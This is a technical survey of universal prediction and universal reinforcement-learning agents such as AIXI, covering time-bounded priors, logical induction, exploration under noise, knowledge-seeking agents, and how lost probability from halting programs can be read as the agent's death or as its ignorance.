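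| Prior | Generator with its seed | Copying program | Equal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^−2256 | 2^−n | 2,256 bits |
| S_Kt | 2^−2256 / (1,000n) | 2^−n / n | about 2,266 bits |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^−4512 / (1,000n) | 2^−2n / n | about 2,261 bits |

The time penalty therefore delays the discovery of the generator by only five or ten bits. Until then, S_Kt gives each continuation a probability of about one half. Schmidhuber's prior gives each about one quarter, because copying another bit divides the probability by four, and normalisation raises both to one half. After the discovery, both priors assign increasing probability to each next bit of the generator's output. They penalise the time it takes to run the right program, but a fast observer's difficulty is finding that program.

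Filan and colleagues proved the first general loss bounds for predictors of this kind. Their bound for S_Kt applies to any source whose probabilities a polynomial-time algorithm can calculate to within a constant factor. Let L be the expected loss of a predictor that knows the source, with a loss between 0 and 1 per bit. The predictor based on S_Kt then has an expected loss of at most

L + 2D + 2√(LD),

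where D grows no faster than a multiple of log n. In place of the constant factor in M's dominance, S_Kt has a factor that grows like a power of n, and the logarithm of this factor gives D. For a deterministic source L is zero, so the number of errors grows at most logarithmically.

The same reasoning limits S_Kt's total error on the generator's output to about 1,585 after a million bits and 1,591 after a billion. For Schmidhuber's prior, the limit after a million bits is about 3,148. Filan and colleagues also proved a logarithmic bound for his prior on sequences that a program can print in polynomial time, but they have no useful bound for random sources and suspect that none holds. A possible reason is that doubling the penalty for program length squares the weights. For the die that shows On with probability 5/6, a rough calculation suggests that the prior would turn odds of 5 to 1 into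 something like 25 to 1.

Unlike M, both priors are computable. The known methods for approximating a string's prior probability take time exponential in the string's length for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential for S_Kt. The diagonal argument rules out polynomial time for either prior. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, the sequence built to make it fail would also be easy to compute, so the predictor would have to learn that sequence. Vladimir Vovk constructed a polynomial-time predictor in 1989, but it requires fixing limits on the sources' running time and program length in advance.

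Filan and colleagues also proved that forecasting with Schmidhuber's prior takes polynomial time along any sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time. This includes the output of a pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed. The result is still compatible with cryptography because the constant in their bound is on the order of 2^4512, or 10^1358, for a program of 2,256 bits.

### Digits that look random to a reasoner

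Some deterministic facts take too long to compute, even for someone who knows the program that generates them. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, gives the example of very distant decimal digits of π. The nth statement in their sequence is that the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7. The function Ack grows so fast that computing these digits soon becomes infeasible. Each statement is either true or false, but a reasoner who can't compute the digit in time should give the statement a probability of about 10 per cent.

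A logical inductor assigns daily prices to mathematical statements, like a betting market, so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A sequence of statements is pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to this market, if a proportion p of the statements are true in every infinite selection that can be made efficiently, even one that uses the prices. The price of the nth statement on day n then provably converges to p. If prices kept falling noticeably below p, a trader could profit by buying whenever this happened. For the digits of π, this convergence depends on the plausible but unproved assumption that no efficient selection does better than chance. The price of each individual statement still goes to 0 or 1 over time.

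A second theorem covers sequences in which the overall frequency of true statements never settles. Suppose statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the statements in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on the parity of one distant digit of π. When a cluster ends, it contains about nine tenths of the statements so far, so the frequency can keep swinging forever. The right probability for a new statement is still one half. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues consider only selections that place a limited total weight on statements whose answers are not yet available, so that a cluster of 1,000 statements doesn't count as 1,000 independent tests.

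The generator with a fixed 256-bit seed is not pseudorandom in this sense. A strategy with the seed built in runs in polynomial time, so the prices must eventually converge to the correct bits. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and the prices could stay near one half for longer than anyone could observe.

### Fast prediction for every fast source

Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed in 1990 that one-way functions are the only obstacle to fast universal prediction. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives a modern version of their theorem. A universal extrapolator takes the output of any fast random process and samples random bits that could have produced it, with nearly the correct probabilities. Running the process further with those bits then gives a forecast. Apart from technicalities about input lengths, fast universal extrapolators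 exist if and only if one-way functions do not.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, describe a recent theorem about a time-limited version of Solomonoff's method. If a fast randomised algorithm can distinguish strings with a short, fast program from strings with no short program at all, then a fast predictor can learn every fast random source. Suppose a source has a 2,000-bit program that prints one bit at a time, and we want forecasts within 0.1 of the true probabilities on 90 per cent of the bits. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem requires about 2 × 10^14 bits of data, while Solomonoff's predictor, with unlimited time, needs about two million.

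An earlier method of sampling continuations takes time exponential in the data's computational depth, which is the difference between the data's description length with a time limit and without one. For some sources, this depth is as large as the source's program. The new method divides the data into blocks. It gives the candidate programs all earlier blocks as input that doesn't add to their length, so only the current block has to count as evidence. The total depth is limited, so when it is divided among many blocks, most of them have little.

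The theorem does not threaten cryptography, because the algorithm it assumes would already break every pseudorandom generator. Pseudorandom output has a short, fast program, while coin flips almost certainly have no short program, so the algorithm could tell them apart. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) shows that if it is hard on average to compute the exact length of the shortest polynomial-time program for a random string, then one-way functions exist.

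Predicting only labels is easier. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that receives inputs from an unknown random process and predicts the label that a fixed rule gives each one. For example, the rule might give label 1 to every number above some cutoff. An adversary could defeat the learner by always choosing the next number from the gap where the cutoff might still lie. Voitovych and colleagues assume instead that a program can sample the inputs within a known polynomial time limit. They construct a single algorithm whose share of wrong labels approaches zero for every such process. It works for any class of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way (1 for thresholds).

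The algorithm uses a universal simulator, a distribution that is fast to sample and close to the distribution of every process within the time limit. It uses samples from the simulator to find a small set of rules that can represent the whole class, then weights these rules by their past performance. It can therefore learn a threshold on pseudorandom numbers without being able to predict the next number.

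The guarantee again takes very long to become useful when the source is complicated. If a 2,000-bit generator with a random seed supplies the inputs and the algorithm draws T² samples to predict T labels, the bound on errors per label is about 2,000/log₂ T, ignoring constants. This bound is uninformative until T approaches 2^2000, and Voitovych and colleagues proved that no algorithm limited to such samples can do much better in the worst case. If the learner could sample from the simulator's continuations of the data so far, the corresponding bound for thresholds would be about 45,000 errors in a million labels. But continuing a pseudorandom sequence correctly means predicting it, so no fast method can draw those samples if one-way functions exist.

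## How AIXI chooses actions when its observations are noisy

An agent's actions partly determine what it sees next, whereas a predictor's forecasts have no effect on the data. AIXI therefore needs hypotheses about how the world would respond to each possible action. It also has to weigh the reward from an action against what it would learn from the result, and it usually learns less from each result when its observations are noisy.

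### Actions, percepts and environments

In round t, the agent takes an action a_t and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that selects an action, possibly at random, after every history.

A hypothesis about the environment gives a probability to any row of percepts, provided that the agent takes a certain row of actions. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes this probability as ν(e₁…e_t || a₁…a_t). The actions come after the double bar because they are inputs, to which the hypothesis assigns no probability. Such a function is a chronological semimeasure if percepts never depend on later actions and if, for every next action a,

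sum over e of ν(e₁…e_t e || a₁…a_t a) ≤ ν(e₁…e_t || a₁…a_t).

Any shortfall is the probability that no further percept arrives.

AIXI combines all the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures in a universal mixture:

ξ(e₁…e_t || a₁…a_t) = sum over ν of 2^−K(ν) ν(e₁…e_t || a₁…a_t).

One can also build the mixture ξ from programs, as with M. Each program must print its percept for a round before it reads the next action, and a program of length ℓ has weight 2^−ℓ. Hutter's original 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, shows that the two forms agree up to a constant factor and that ξ dominates every hypothesis in its class.

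When a percept e arrives after the history h and the action a, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of ν by ν(e | ha)/ξ(e | ha). An action by itself does not change the weights. The weight of a deterministic hypothesis falls to zero at the first percept that contradicts it, while the weight of a hypothesis that allows for noise only decreases. Leike lists noise in the environment, noise in the sensors and modelling errors as sources of randomness. AIXI does not treat these separately, because a hypothesis covers everything between the agent's action and its next percept.

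### Discounting and the value of a policy

Rewards could continue forever, so their plain sum might be infinite. AIXI multiplies the reward in round k by a discount weight γ_k, and these weights have a finite total. With Γ_t for the sum of the weights from round t onwards, the value of a policy π in an environment ν is

V(h) = (1/Γ_t) × expected value of (γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …),

where the expectation assumes the history h. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1. The most common choice is geometric discounting, γ_k = γ^k for a fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 rounds carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight.

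AIXI is the policy with the highest value under ξ. With geometric discounting, this highest value satisfies

V*(h) = max over a of sum over e of ξ(e | ha) × [(1 − γ) r + γ V*(hae)],

where r is the reward in e, and AIXI takes an action that attains the maximum. V* appears on both sides because the agent plans its later choices in the same way, using whatever it will have learned by then. If one writes the formula out for many rounds, it alternates between averaging over percepts and maximising over actions, which is why it has the name expectimax.

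Leike notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the best policy the same if the interaction is certain to continue. The range from 0 to 1 is therefore a convenience, but the rewards must be bounded to keep the sums finite and the best action well defined.

### A choice between two levers

Suppose an agent has two levers. The steady lever gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The uncertain lever always gives 1 under one hypothesis, "full", and always gives 0 under the other, "empty". The two hypotheses have equal weight. In a single round, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, so the agent pulls the steady lever.

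With two equally weighted rounds, pulling the steady lever twice yields 1.2. If the agent tries the uncertain lever first, it expects 0.5 from the first round and then knows which hypothesis is true. In the second round, it will get 1 if the lever is full, and otherwise it will switch to the steady lever for 0.6. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.3, so the agent now starts with the uncertain lever. The value formula already includes this benefit of learning, so the agent needs no separate instruction to explore.

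If noise reverses one in five of the uncertain lever's payouts, a full lever pays 1 with probability 0.8 and an empty one with probability 0.2. The first pull is still worth 0.5, but its result no longer shows for certain whether the lever is full. After a payout of 1, the weight of "full" is 0.8 and another pull is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a payout of 0, the steady lever is better, at 0.6. Trying the uncertain lever first is therefore worth 0.5 + ½ × 0.68 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.14 over two pulls. Pulling the steady lever twice is worth 1.2, so the agent never tries the uncertain one.

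With more rounds, the agent has more chances to use what it learns. With three rounds, the best plan that starts with the uncertain lever is worth 1.796, slightly less than the steady lever's 1.8. With four, it is worth 2.452, more than the steady lever's 2.4, so exploration becomes worthwhile at four rounds instead of two.

### Noise in observations and in rewards

Noise in an observation affects the decision only through the agent's beliefs. If the payouts are reliable again and there is only one round, a lamp that perfectly indicates beforehand whether the uncertain lever is full raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.8. A lamp that is right 80 per cent of the time raises it to ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.7. A lamp that is right only 55 per cent of the time does not raise it at all, because even after a favourable signal the uncertain lever's expected reward is 0.55, which is less than the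 0.6 from the other lever.

Noise unrelated to the question cancels out. Suppose the agent also sees a screen of 1,000 coin flips. Both hypotheses give what it sees on the screen probability 2^−1000, so the ratio between their weights stays the same. AIXI's mixture also contains programs that connect the screen to the levers, but it contains the true environment too, so dominance limits how much the other programs can worsen the forecasts.

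Noise in the reward also changes what AIXI tries to get, because it counts the reward it receives, even if its designers meant to send a different one. If a loose wire turns 70 per cent of an empty lever's 0s into 1s, that lever gives 0.7 on average, and AIXI will prefer it to the steady lever once it has learned this. When AIXI has nothing more to learn about two levers, it compares them only by their average reward, so one that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0 is worth exactly as much to it as one that always gives 0.6.

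AIXI can treat its observations as random without making its own guesses random. In one card game, cards are dealt at random, blue 70 per cent of the time and red otherwise, and the player gets a point for each correct guess. People who look for a pattern tend to guess blue in about 70 per cent of rounds, which makes them right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A participant in *Solomonoff induction on a random string* observed that AIXI would settle on a probability of about 70 per cent for blue and then guess blue every time. It would get about 700 cards in 1,000 right, compared with 580 for the people looking for a pattern. AIXI does consider very complicated patterns, but it doesn't base its guess on any one of them.

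Some other universal agents do act on one hypothesis at a time. In Thompson sampling, as Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) describe it in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows the best policy for it until the next draw. If it draws "blue with probability 0.7", it guesses blue throughout. But if the hypotheses are deterministic programs that print particular cards, it guesses whatever the chosen program prints, and is again right only about 58 per cent of the time. So this agent would play differently depending on which of the two ways the universal mixture is written, although AIXI's forecasts are the same for both.

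Another agent uses the simplest hypothesis that the data have not ruled out. In the version Aslanides describes for AIXIjs, a set of browser demonstrations, the agent keeps a hypothesis until its probability falls to exactly zero. This rule fails when observations are noisy. If "blue with probability 0.5" has a shorter program than "blue with probability 0.7", no sequence of cards will ever rule it out. Aslanides and colleagues give a version that also takes into account how well each hypothesis fits the data, much like Milovanov's predictor for random sequences.

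Aslanides and colleagues tested approximations of several agents in small mazes. In most runs, one tile held a hidden dispenser that paid 100 points with probability 0.75 for each step the agent spent there. Each unpaid step on a tile therefore divides the odds that the dispenser is there by four, and five unpaid steps divide them by 1,024. The approximation of AIXI did worse when the dispenser always paid, even though a single unpaid step was then enough to rule out a tile. The researchers explain that it rejected hypotheses so fast that few remained for its planner to work with, and that the planner usually looked only six steps ahead, a limit AIXI itself does not have.

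### What AIXI learns about actions it never takes

Solomonoff's convergence theorem also applies to the histories that the agent actually produces. If the agent follows a policy π in the true environment μ, the probability of a history is the product of π's probabilities for the actions and μ's probabilities for the percepts. Replacing μ with ξ changes only the percept probabilities, so π cancels out of the ratio between the history's probabilities under μ and ξ. Dominance therefore limits the total error as it does for a sequence predictor, whichever policy the agent follows.

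A decision depends on whole futures, and for these there is a stronger result. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that under a condition weaker than dominance, two probability measures eventually agree about every event in the rest of the sequence, however distant. Leike used this kind of convergence, called strong merging, to show that

V_ξ^π(h) − V_μ^π(h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history grows. Here V_ξ^π is the value that the agent expects from its policy and V_μ^π is the policy's true value. The proof relies on the limits on reward. If the two measures differ by at most 0.01 on every future event, their averages of any quantity between 0 and 1 also differ by at most 0.01. Without a bound on the rewards, a tiny error in a probability could still produce a large error in the value. Hutter had earlier proved that the difference goes to zero on average.

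No similar result holds for actions the agent doesn't take. In a modified version of the card game, the card is always red when the player guesses red, but still blue with probability 0.7 when the player guesses blue. The best policy is now to guess red every time. Suppose the agent gives this version a weight of 0.001 and the ordinary game a weight of 0.999, and uses γ = 0.99.

Guessing red once costs about 0.4 points in the current round, because the ordinary game pays 0.7 for blue and 0.3 for red. If the odd rule is true, knowing it would add 0.3 points to every later round, or about 30 points after discounting. Multiplied by 0.001, that comes to 0.03 points, so the agent guesses blue. Both hypotheses give the same probabilities to cards that follow a blue guess, so their weights never change and the agent never guesses red. Its estimate of its own policy's value is exactly right, at 0.7,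 although it could be getting 1. (A prior that attaches a threat to the untried action can discourage the test even more.)

A more patient agent would find out, because with γ = 0.9999 the possible discovery is worth about 3 points, while guessing red until the first blue card appears loses about 0.6 points. But patience doesn't solve the problem in general. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a theorem of Lattimore and Hutter that covers every deterministic policy, including AIXI's. For any such policy and any margin below 1/4, there is an environment in which the policy's value never stays within that margin of the best possible value.

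Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, takes a random action with a small fixed probability. If that probability were 1 per cent, it would guess red in about one round in 200, which would lower its score in the ordinary game by 0.002 points per round. AIQI uses noisy observations to predict its own future reward but, unlike AIXI, doesn't have to predict the observations themselves, so complicated pictures that have no bearing on reward don't add to what it must learn. The online version of M has the same advantage when it classifies films. Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen distance of the best value, provided one of its hypotheses correctly describes the rewards its own policy will bring.

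### Rewards for surprise and for information

One could also make exploration the agent's goal. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that has no external reward and tries to explore its world as well as possible. It keeps AIXI's mixture and its method of planning, but it gets more utility from a percept the less probable that percept was. Aslanides and colleagues give two versions:

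square utility: u(e) = −ξ(e)

Shannon utility: u(e) = −log₂ ξ(e)

where ξ(e) is short for the probability of e given the history and the latest action. The Shannon utility is the percept's log loss, so this agent looks for situations it predicts badly.

Seeking outcomes it cannot predict is a good way for an agent to learn in a deterministic environment. Every hypothesis predicts one definite percept, so if the agent is unsure what will happen, its hypotheses must disagree, and the result will eliminate some of them. Orseau proved that the agent's value converges to the best possible for a class of planning horizons. But the method fails when the environment itself is random. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that his agent might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television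 forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this with an agent that gets its utility from changes in its beliefs. Write w for the weights of its hypotheses and define their entropy as

Ent(w) = −(sum over ν of w_ν log₂ w_ν),

which is zero when one hypothesis has all the weight. The utility of a percept is then its information gain,

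u(e) = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e).

Its expected value is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the hypotheses' forecasts from the mixture's forecast, weighted by w. If every hypothesis makes the same forecast, the expected value is zero, however random that forecast is.

An agent might have two hypotheses, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and a choice of three actions. It can flip a fair coin, which both hypotheses describe correctly. It can open a box that contains a 1 under the first hypothesis and a 0 under the second. Or it can flip a bent coin, which lands heads with probability 3/4 under the first and 1/4 under the second. The expected Shannon utility of each action is the expected information gain plus the average entropy of the hypotheses' own forecasts, which is noise.

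| Action | Expected surprise (bits) | Noise (bits) | Expected information (bits) | Expected square utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Open the box | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 | −0.82 |
| Flip the bent coin | 0.881 | 0.811 | 0.070 | −0.58 |

Both surprise-seeking agents choose the fair coin. Planning further ahead doesn't change their choice, because every later flip is also worth a full bit of surprise and opening the box would use up a turn. The information-seeking agent opens the box. After that it has nothing left to learn, and all three actions are worth zero to it.

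Information gain can be negative for a single observation. If the bent coin lands tails, the weights move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy rises by 0.34 bits. Heads is more likely and lowers the entropy by 0.25 bits, so the average gain is positive, at the 0.07 bits shown in the table.

A richer source of noise is even more attractive to a surprise-seeker. A source that shows one of 1,024 equally likely pictures at each step supplies ten bits of surprise per step for as long as the agent watches. A pseudorandom source would eventually stop surprising an ideal surprise-seeker, because the universal mixture would learn the generator and its seed.

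In the mazes of Aslanides and colleagues, a tile that produced random percepts could trap the surprise-seeking agents, and so could an ordinary dispenser. When an agent knew everything about the maze except the dispenser's location, finding it left nothing more to learn, and the dispenser's irregular rewards became the only source of surprise. The surprise-seeking agents stayed there, while the information-seeking agent wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze. The difference was larger when the agents also had to learn the layout. In one such run, the information-seeking agent walked past the dispenser and had discovered over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

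Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, a guarantee that AIXI lacks, but their agent doesn't pursue ordinary rewards. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp pursues both information and reward. As Leike and Hutter explain, it seeks information for a while whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise acts like AIXI. The threshold falls towards zero over time. In the altered card game, a red guess offers about 0.0017 bits of information, and this amount doesn't shrink while the agent keeps guessing blue. The threshold eventually drops below it, so BayesExp tests red. Pure noise never triggers such a test. If the discount function meets a condition that geometric discounting satisfies, the average gap between BayesExp's value and the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment, including random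 ones.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

AIXI never predicts its own actions, because its hypotheses take them as inputs. A physical agent is part of the world it reasons about, and the laws that produce its percepts also produce its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant they call joint AIXI, which treats the whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂… as one sequence and applies the ordinary universal mixture for sequences to it.

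Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose that under one hypothesis the player guesses blue with probability 0.9 and the card is blue with probability 0.7, while under another the player guesses blue with probability 0.1 and the card is blue with probability 0.3. The two hypotheses have equal weight. AIXI does not update on its own guess, so it gives a blue card a probability of 0.5 whatever it guesses. For joint AIXI, guessing blue raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9 and the probability of a blue card to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Guessing red raises the probability of a red card by the same amount. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what taking it would reveal about the world.

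Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything about which actions will occur, so they assume an adversary chooses them. The percepts then become the selected bits in a sequence whose other bits are arbitrary, and the theorems of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane apply directly. In the simplest environment, each percept is a copy of the action just taken. Because unnormalised M can fail on repeated bits, Wyeth and Hutter conclude that for some infinite sequence of actions, the unnormalised joint mixture's probability for the whole sequence of correct percepts falls to zero. AIXI's mixture keeps that probability above a positive constant because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses, so the joint mixture doesn't dominate AIXI's.

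With Solomonoff's normalisation, the joint mixture's probability for the correct next percept converges to 1 in any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the actions are, as long as percepts keep arriving. AIXI's guarantee is still stronger, because its total error in the copying environment is finite, whereas Bauwens and Kuznetsov's later work on repeated bits implies that the joint mixture's errors there can add up to infinity for some sequences of actions.

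The question is open for noisy environments. Lattimore and colleagues left the same question unanswered for rules that give only probabilities, and Wyeth and Hutter think a positive answer is unlikely. A negative answer would not show that joint AIXI fails in practice, because its own policy chooses the actions and may never produce the harmful sequences.

The difficulty disappears if the agent's hypotheses include the true process that generates both its actions and its percepts. Joint AIXI doesn't meet this condition, because its policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) meets it with reflective oracles, which let a hypothesis describe an agent that uses the same oracle. The agents' joint predictions then converge to the true probabilities even when the environment is random. The agents still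 treat their actions as evidence, so an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself can expect that if it cooperates, the copy will too.

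## Probability lost to programs that stop producing output

AIXI's mixture, like M, includes programs that halt or go on computing forever without printing anything more, because no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities of the possible next percepts therefore add up to less than 1. An agent has to put a value on the missing probability, and different values lead to different actions.

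Campbell, in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, gives the example of a semimeasure ν with ν(010) = 0.6, ν(0100) = 0.3 and ν(0101) = 0.1. The other 0.2 is the semimeasure loss after 010. In general,

L(x) = ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1).

Dividing by ν(010) gives a probability of 1/2 that the next symbol is 0, 1/6 that it is 1, and 1/3 that there is none.

### Forecasting an ending

Solomonoff normalised M because he wanted forecasts for sequences that never end. Campbell would leave M unnormalised and forecast three outcomes: a 0, a 1 or no more output. M dominates other semimeasures even in the probability they give to an ending, whereas normalised M gives every ending probability zero. Campbell borrows an example from Chris Wallace, a process that describes all the stable isotopes in order of atomic weight and stops after lead-208. A good predictor should predict that stop. Campbell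 adds that no physical process can be expected to print forever in a universe heading for heat death.

Sterkenburg objects that the theory is supposed to cover every prediction problem by coding the data in bits, so it should be able to code an ending in bits too. For example, the data could include a signal every second showing whether a new symbol has arrived. When a sequence ends, the data then continue with endless "nothing new" signals, which M learns to predict like any other sequence. But M loses probability on the recoded data too, so this loss must represent something other than the ending, which the code already records.

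### Loss as the agent's death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the next percept never arrives, the agent never acts again. After a history h and an action a, the probability of death is

1 − (sum over e of ν(e | ha)).

They also describe death as a state that the agent can't leave. They add a new percept with reward 0 to any environment ν and give it exactly the probability that ν loses. Once this percept arrives, it repeats in every later round, whatever the agent does. The new environment loses no probability, and every policy has the same value in it as in ν, because the ordinary percepts keep their probabilities and the new one adds only zeros. AIXI therefore acts as if death gave a reward of 0 forever, although its definition doesn't assign death a reward.

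Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example that they call the perilous environment. In each round, the agent can take a safe action for a reward of 1 or a risky action for a reward of 2. The risky action has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weight in round t is 2^−t, so always acting safely is worth

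1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always takes the risk collects its reward in round t with probability 2^−t, which makes this policy worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

AIXI's usual value therefore favours the safe action.

Hutter's original definition of value for an unlimited future counts only the rewards in histories that never end, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI*. An agent that uses this definition will choose a tiny reward followed by endless zeros over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world. In the perilous environment, the agent values the risky policy at 0 because the probability of surviving the risk forever is zero. The usual definition counts every reward received. It also allows a computation to converge on a nearly optimal policy, which is impossible for some versions of the original definition.

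### Survival as evidence of safety

An agent can't learn from its own death, and this distorts what it learns from surviving. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 1/10 in every round, and the agent also considers a safe environment that gives the same percepts but never kills it. Each round the agent survives multiplies the odds of the true environment against the safe one by 0.9. If these odds start at 100 to 1, they fall to about 1 to 2 after 50 rounds.

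Martin and colleagues proved that such odds never rise, and that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero as its history grows, even if the real danger stays the same. The limit applies only to an agent that survives forever, and an agent that faces a 1/10 risk of death at each step will almost certainly die.

AIXI gains this confidence only about actions it actually takes. In the perilous environment, let w be the weight of the safe twin, where the risky action always pays 2. If the only other hypothesis is the perilous environment itself, always taking the risk is worth

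2w + (2/3)(1 − w),

which is more than 1 when w is above 1/4. An agent that starts above this threshold takes the risk, and each survival doubles the odds of the twin, so it grows more confident until it dies. An agent that starts below the threshold acts safely. Both hypotheses predict the same result for the safe action, so its weights never change, and it goes on believing that the risky action might kill it. Martin and colleagues make the same point with an agent that never jumps off a cliff, and so never becomes sure that it would survive the fall.

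### Subtracting a constant from every reward

Subtracting a constant from every reward can change the best policy when a semimeasure loses probability, because the subtraction then applies only while the agent is alive. If we subtract 3 in the perilous environment, the rewards become −2 and −1. The value of the safe policy falls by 3, from 1 to −2, but the value of the risky policy falls by only 1, from 2/3 to −1/3, so the risky policy becomes better. Subtracting any constant greater than one half has the same effect, so the order can change even when both rewards stay positive.

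Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to kill it if no reward is negative and some action has a positive value. They also proved that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes a certainly fatal action as soon as one is available, because death gives a total of 0, which is better than anything it could get by living. Designers can avoid this dependence on the sign of the rewards by including an explicit death percept whose reward they shift along with the others. Martin and colleagues also suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, since the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

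### Loss as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match the chance of death. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal account of the work, Wyeth argues that the loss can be higher or lower than the chance of death. Programs are most likely to stop after histories with short descriptions. The history up to the agent's destruction may have a short description, but so do many histories that end at uneventful moments, such as the end of round 2^20. AIXI might also expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end, because its hypotheses can keep predicting the blank signal of a broken camera.

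On the alternative reading, a program that stops has only failed to make further predictions, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The semimeasure then represents a credal set containing every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In Campbell's example, the probability of a 0 after 010 can be anywhere from 1/2 to 5/6, and the probability of a 1 from 1/6 to 1/2.

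An agent still needs a single number for each policy. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a payoff f that is never negative is

integral from 0 to infinity of ν(f ≥ b) db.

The integral adds up, over all levels b, the probability that ν guarantees for a payoff of at least b. Suppose a bet after 010 pays 10 if the next bit is 0 and 4 if it is 1. A payoff of at least 4 is certain, which contributes 4 to the integral. For levels between 4 and 10, the guaranteed probability is 1/2, which contributes 6 × 1/2 = 3, so the bet is worth 7. Assigning all the missing probability to the worse outcome gives the same result, since 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/2 = 7.

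This agreement holds for all bounded payoffs, because the Choquet integral is the lowest expected value that any measure in the credal set gives. An agent that maximises it therefore chooses the policy with the best worst case. Wyeth imagines a malevolent character called Murphy, who may move each piece of missing probability to any continuation of the history where it went missing.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, Murphy's worst continuation pays 0 forever, and the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value. But in the perilous environment the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst he can do is pay 1 in every remaining round. This adds

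(1/2 − 1/4) + (1/4 − 1/16) + (1/8 − 1/64) + … = 2/3

to the value of the risky policy, which rises to 4/3. The pessimistic agent therefore takes the risk. If we add 0 to the list of possible rewards, the value goes back to 2/3 and the agent acts safely, even though the environment never pays a 0. That is an uncomfortable amount of influence for a reward that exists only on paper.

The Choquet integral has a computational advantage. If a continuous utility function and the probabilities of histories can both be approximated by rising estimates, so can the value. This can fail when finished histories get other kinds of utilities, because the probability that a history ends at a particular point is estimated by subtracting one rising estimate from another, and the result can rise or fall. The advantage doesn't directly improve on Leike and Hutter's approximation of AIXI, which needs only estimates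 that eventually converge.

The two readings also place different requirements on a more general utility function that replaces rewards. If the loss is death, the function has to cover finite histories as well as infinite ones. If the loss is ignorance, it only has to cover infinite histories, and each finite history gets the utility of its worst continuation. Either way, Wyeth and Hutter require the function to be continuous, which means roughly that the far future can change the utility only slightly. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent gets a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in round t. Waiting one more round always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

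Wyeth wrote in the informal account that he saw no obvious philosophical reason why ignorance should make an agent pessimistic. A commenter replied that an agent can't optimise what it is ignorant about, so the results there will probably be worse than those it can control. In the later post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth described the work as one line of evidence that pessimism may be a natural response to ignorance, but added that the implications need further study.

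### Sharing out the missing probability

Normalisation gives the missing probability to the programs that still make predictions. Wyeth considers this a fairly natural, if naive, way to deal with programs that have failed to predict. He thinks this is why normalised M learns to predict repeated bits among arbitrary ones, while unnormalised M can fail to.

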